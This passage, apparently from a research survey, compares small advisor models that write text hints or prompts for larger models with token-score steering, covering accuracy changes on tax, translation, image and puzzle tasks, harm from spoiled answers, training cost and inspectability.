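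Advice from an untrained advisor can reduce accuracy. GPT-4.1 mini calculated 64.8% of tax bills correctly alone, 52.0% with an untrained advisor and 76.8% with a trained one. On MATH-500, a trained seven-billion-parameter advisor did not significantly improve GPT-4o mini's results, because GPT-4o mini already had most of the knowledge the advisor could provide. Replacing ThinkLogit's token scores with written advice may therefore not work well for mathematics.

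Two papers use similar rewards. *Test-Time Hinting for Black-Box Vision-Language Models* (Hou, Mudunuri and colleagues, 2026) trained a four-billion-parameter model to write hints for questions about images and rewarded each hint for its average effect on three strong models. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) trained a nine-billion-parameter model to read ten of a strong model's attempts at a task and write one prompt for the whole task.

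All three papers include tests on strong models not used in training. The table gives changes from the strong model's score without guidance. For translation from Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, the measure is text similarity on a scale of 0 to 100. The other rows are in percentage points.

| Work | Task | Strong model in training | Change | Other strong model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
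| Asawa and colleagues | Tax bills | GPT-4.1 mini | +12.0 | GPT-5.2 | +18.4 |
| Asawa and colleagues | Translation | GPT-4o mini | +12.7 | GPT-5 | +1.6 |
| Asawa and colleagues | Translation | GPT-4o mini | +12.7 | Claude 4.5 Haiku | +4.9 |
| Hou and colleagues | Image questions | Claude 4.5 Haiku | +6.0 | Claude 4.5 Opus | +0.6 |
| Hou and colleagues | Image questions | Claude 4.5 Haiku | +6.0 | Amazon Nova Pro | +1.2 |
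| Singhal and colleagues | Puzzles | gpt-oss-20b | +16.8 | gpt-oss-120b | +12.3 |
| Singhal and colleagues | Puzzles | gpt-oss-20b | +16.8 | Gemma 4 26B | −3.4 |

Guidance often helps the other strong models too, but usually less, partly because they often made fewer mistakes without it. GPT-5 scored 46.2 on translation without advice, compared with 33.1 for GPT-4o mini and 51.6 for a human expert. The tax result is the exception, but that test had only 25 problems.

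The puzzle results suggest that the usefulness of some guidance also depends on the model family. The trained prompt-writer helped a much larger model from the same family almost as much as it helped the model it trained with. Outside that family, it raised GPT-5 nano's average score by only 1.2 points and lowered the scores of the other three models by 1.7 to 3.4 points.

The image results show why harm matters more as the strong model improves. Let $B$ be its accuracy without hints, $R$ the share of its errors that hints repair, and $H$ the share of its correct answers that they spoil. The change in accuracy is

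$$(1-B)R - BH.$$

For a model that is 90% accurate, hints improve the score only if the share of correct answers they spoil ($H$) is less than a ninth of the share of wrong answers they repair ($R$). With Nova Pro, hints repaired 81 wrong answers and spoiled 67 correct ones, a net gain of 14 on 1,145 questions. Zhang and colleagues report totals for ThinkLogit, but not how many answers it repaired and spoiled.

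Hou and colleagues first fine-tuned their small model on hints that had worked, then used reinforcement learning with separate rewards for repairing a wrong answer, preserving a correct one and spoiling a correct one. For Claude 4.5 Haiku, the second stage reduced the share of spoiled answers from 8.0% to 6.0%, while the share of repaired errors stayed at about half. Learning from harmful hints seems useful, which is another reason to add such examples to CoWest's pairs.

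### Text compared with token scores

Text and token scores make different demands on the strong model and on whoever runs it.

| | Text | Token scores |
|---|---|---|
| Access to the strong model | Prompts and answers | Scores for possible next tokens at every step |
| Work for each answer | The weak model writes once, then the strong model answers | Two small models run alongside the strong model for every token |
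| Different vocabularies | No difficulty | Tokens have to be matched |
| What a person can inspect | The complete guidance, before the strong model sees it | Changes in the scores of individual tokens |

*Hindsight Structured Advice Distillation* (2026) also trains a small model to advise a fixed large one. It likewise contrasts written advice with proxy tuning, the earlier form of logit arithmetic, by the access each needs to the large model.

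The weak model's text is usually cheap to use, but training the model to write it can be expensive. Hou and colleagues' method adds one call to a small model for each question. In Asawa and colleagues' three-step variant, the strong model answers each question twice. Training on 200 examples for 20 passes, with eight samples per example in each pass, requires 32,000 answers from the strong model. Asawa and colleagues estimate that this would cost thousands of dollars with a leading model, so they trained with cheaper ones. They also considered averaging several answers for each piece of advice to make the rewards depend less on chance, but found it too expensive.

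CoWest needs far fewer calls because it labels its drafts once, before DPO. ThinkLogit-DPO needs fewer still because the strong model never answers again after reading a draft. But ThinkLogit-DPO's labels don't indicate whether guidance would have changed the strong model's answer.

When the strong model's weights are available, training it directly works better than guiding it, as with token scores. In a translation test by Asawa and colleagues, advice from a three-billion-parameter model raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score from 31.2 to 39.0, while training the larger model directly with reinforcement learning raised it to 42.4.

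People can read text, which is its clearest advantage. In one software task, the advisor's early advice was a long list of general steps for fixing a bug. After training, it gave a single command to find every mention of the faulty property in the code. In another task, the advisor had to discover how long a review each user wanted. After training, its advice for a user who preferred ten words included a target of 8 to 10 words. Someone checking the advice could see what the advisor had learned and correct the advice before it went to the strong model.

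A reader cannot tell from the guidance alone how a strong model will respond to it, though. One prompt that Singhal and colleagues' model wrote during training forbids guessing and asks for every step of a calculation. These are ordinary instructions, and they could help some strong models and not others. The effect has to be measured for each model, including how many correct answers the guidance makes wrong.
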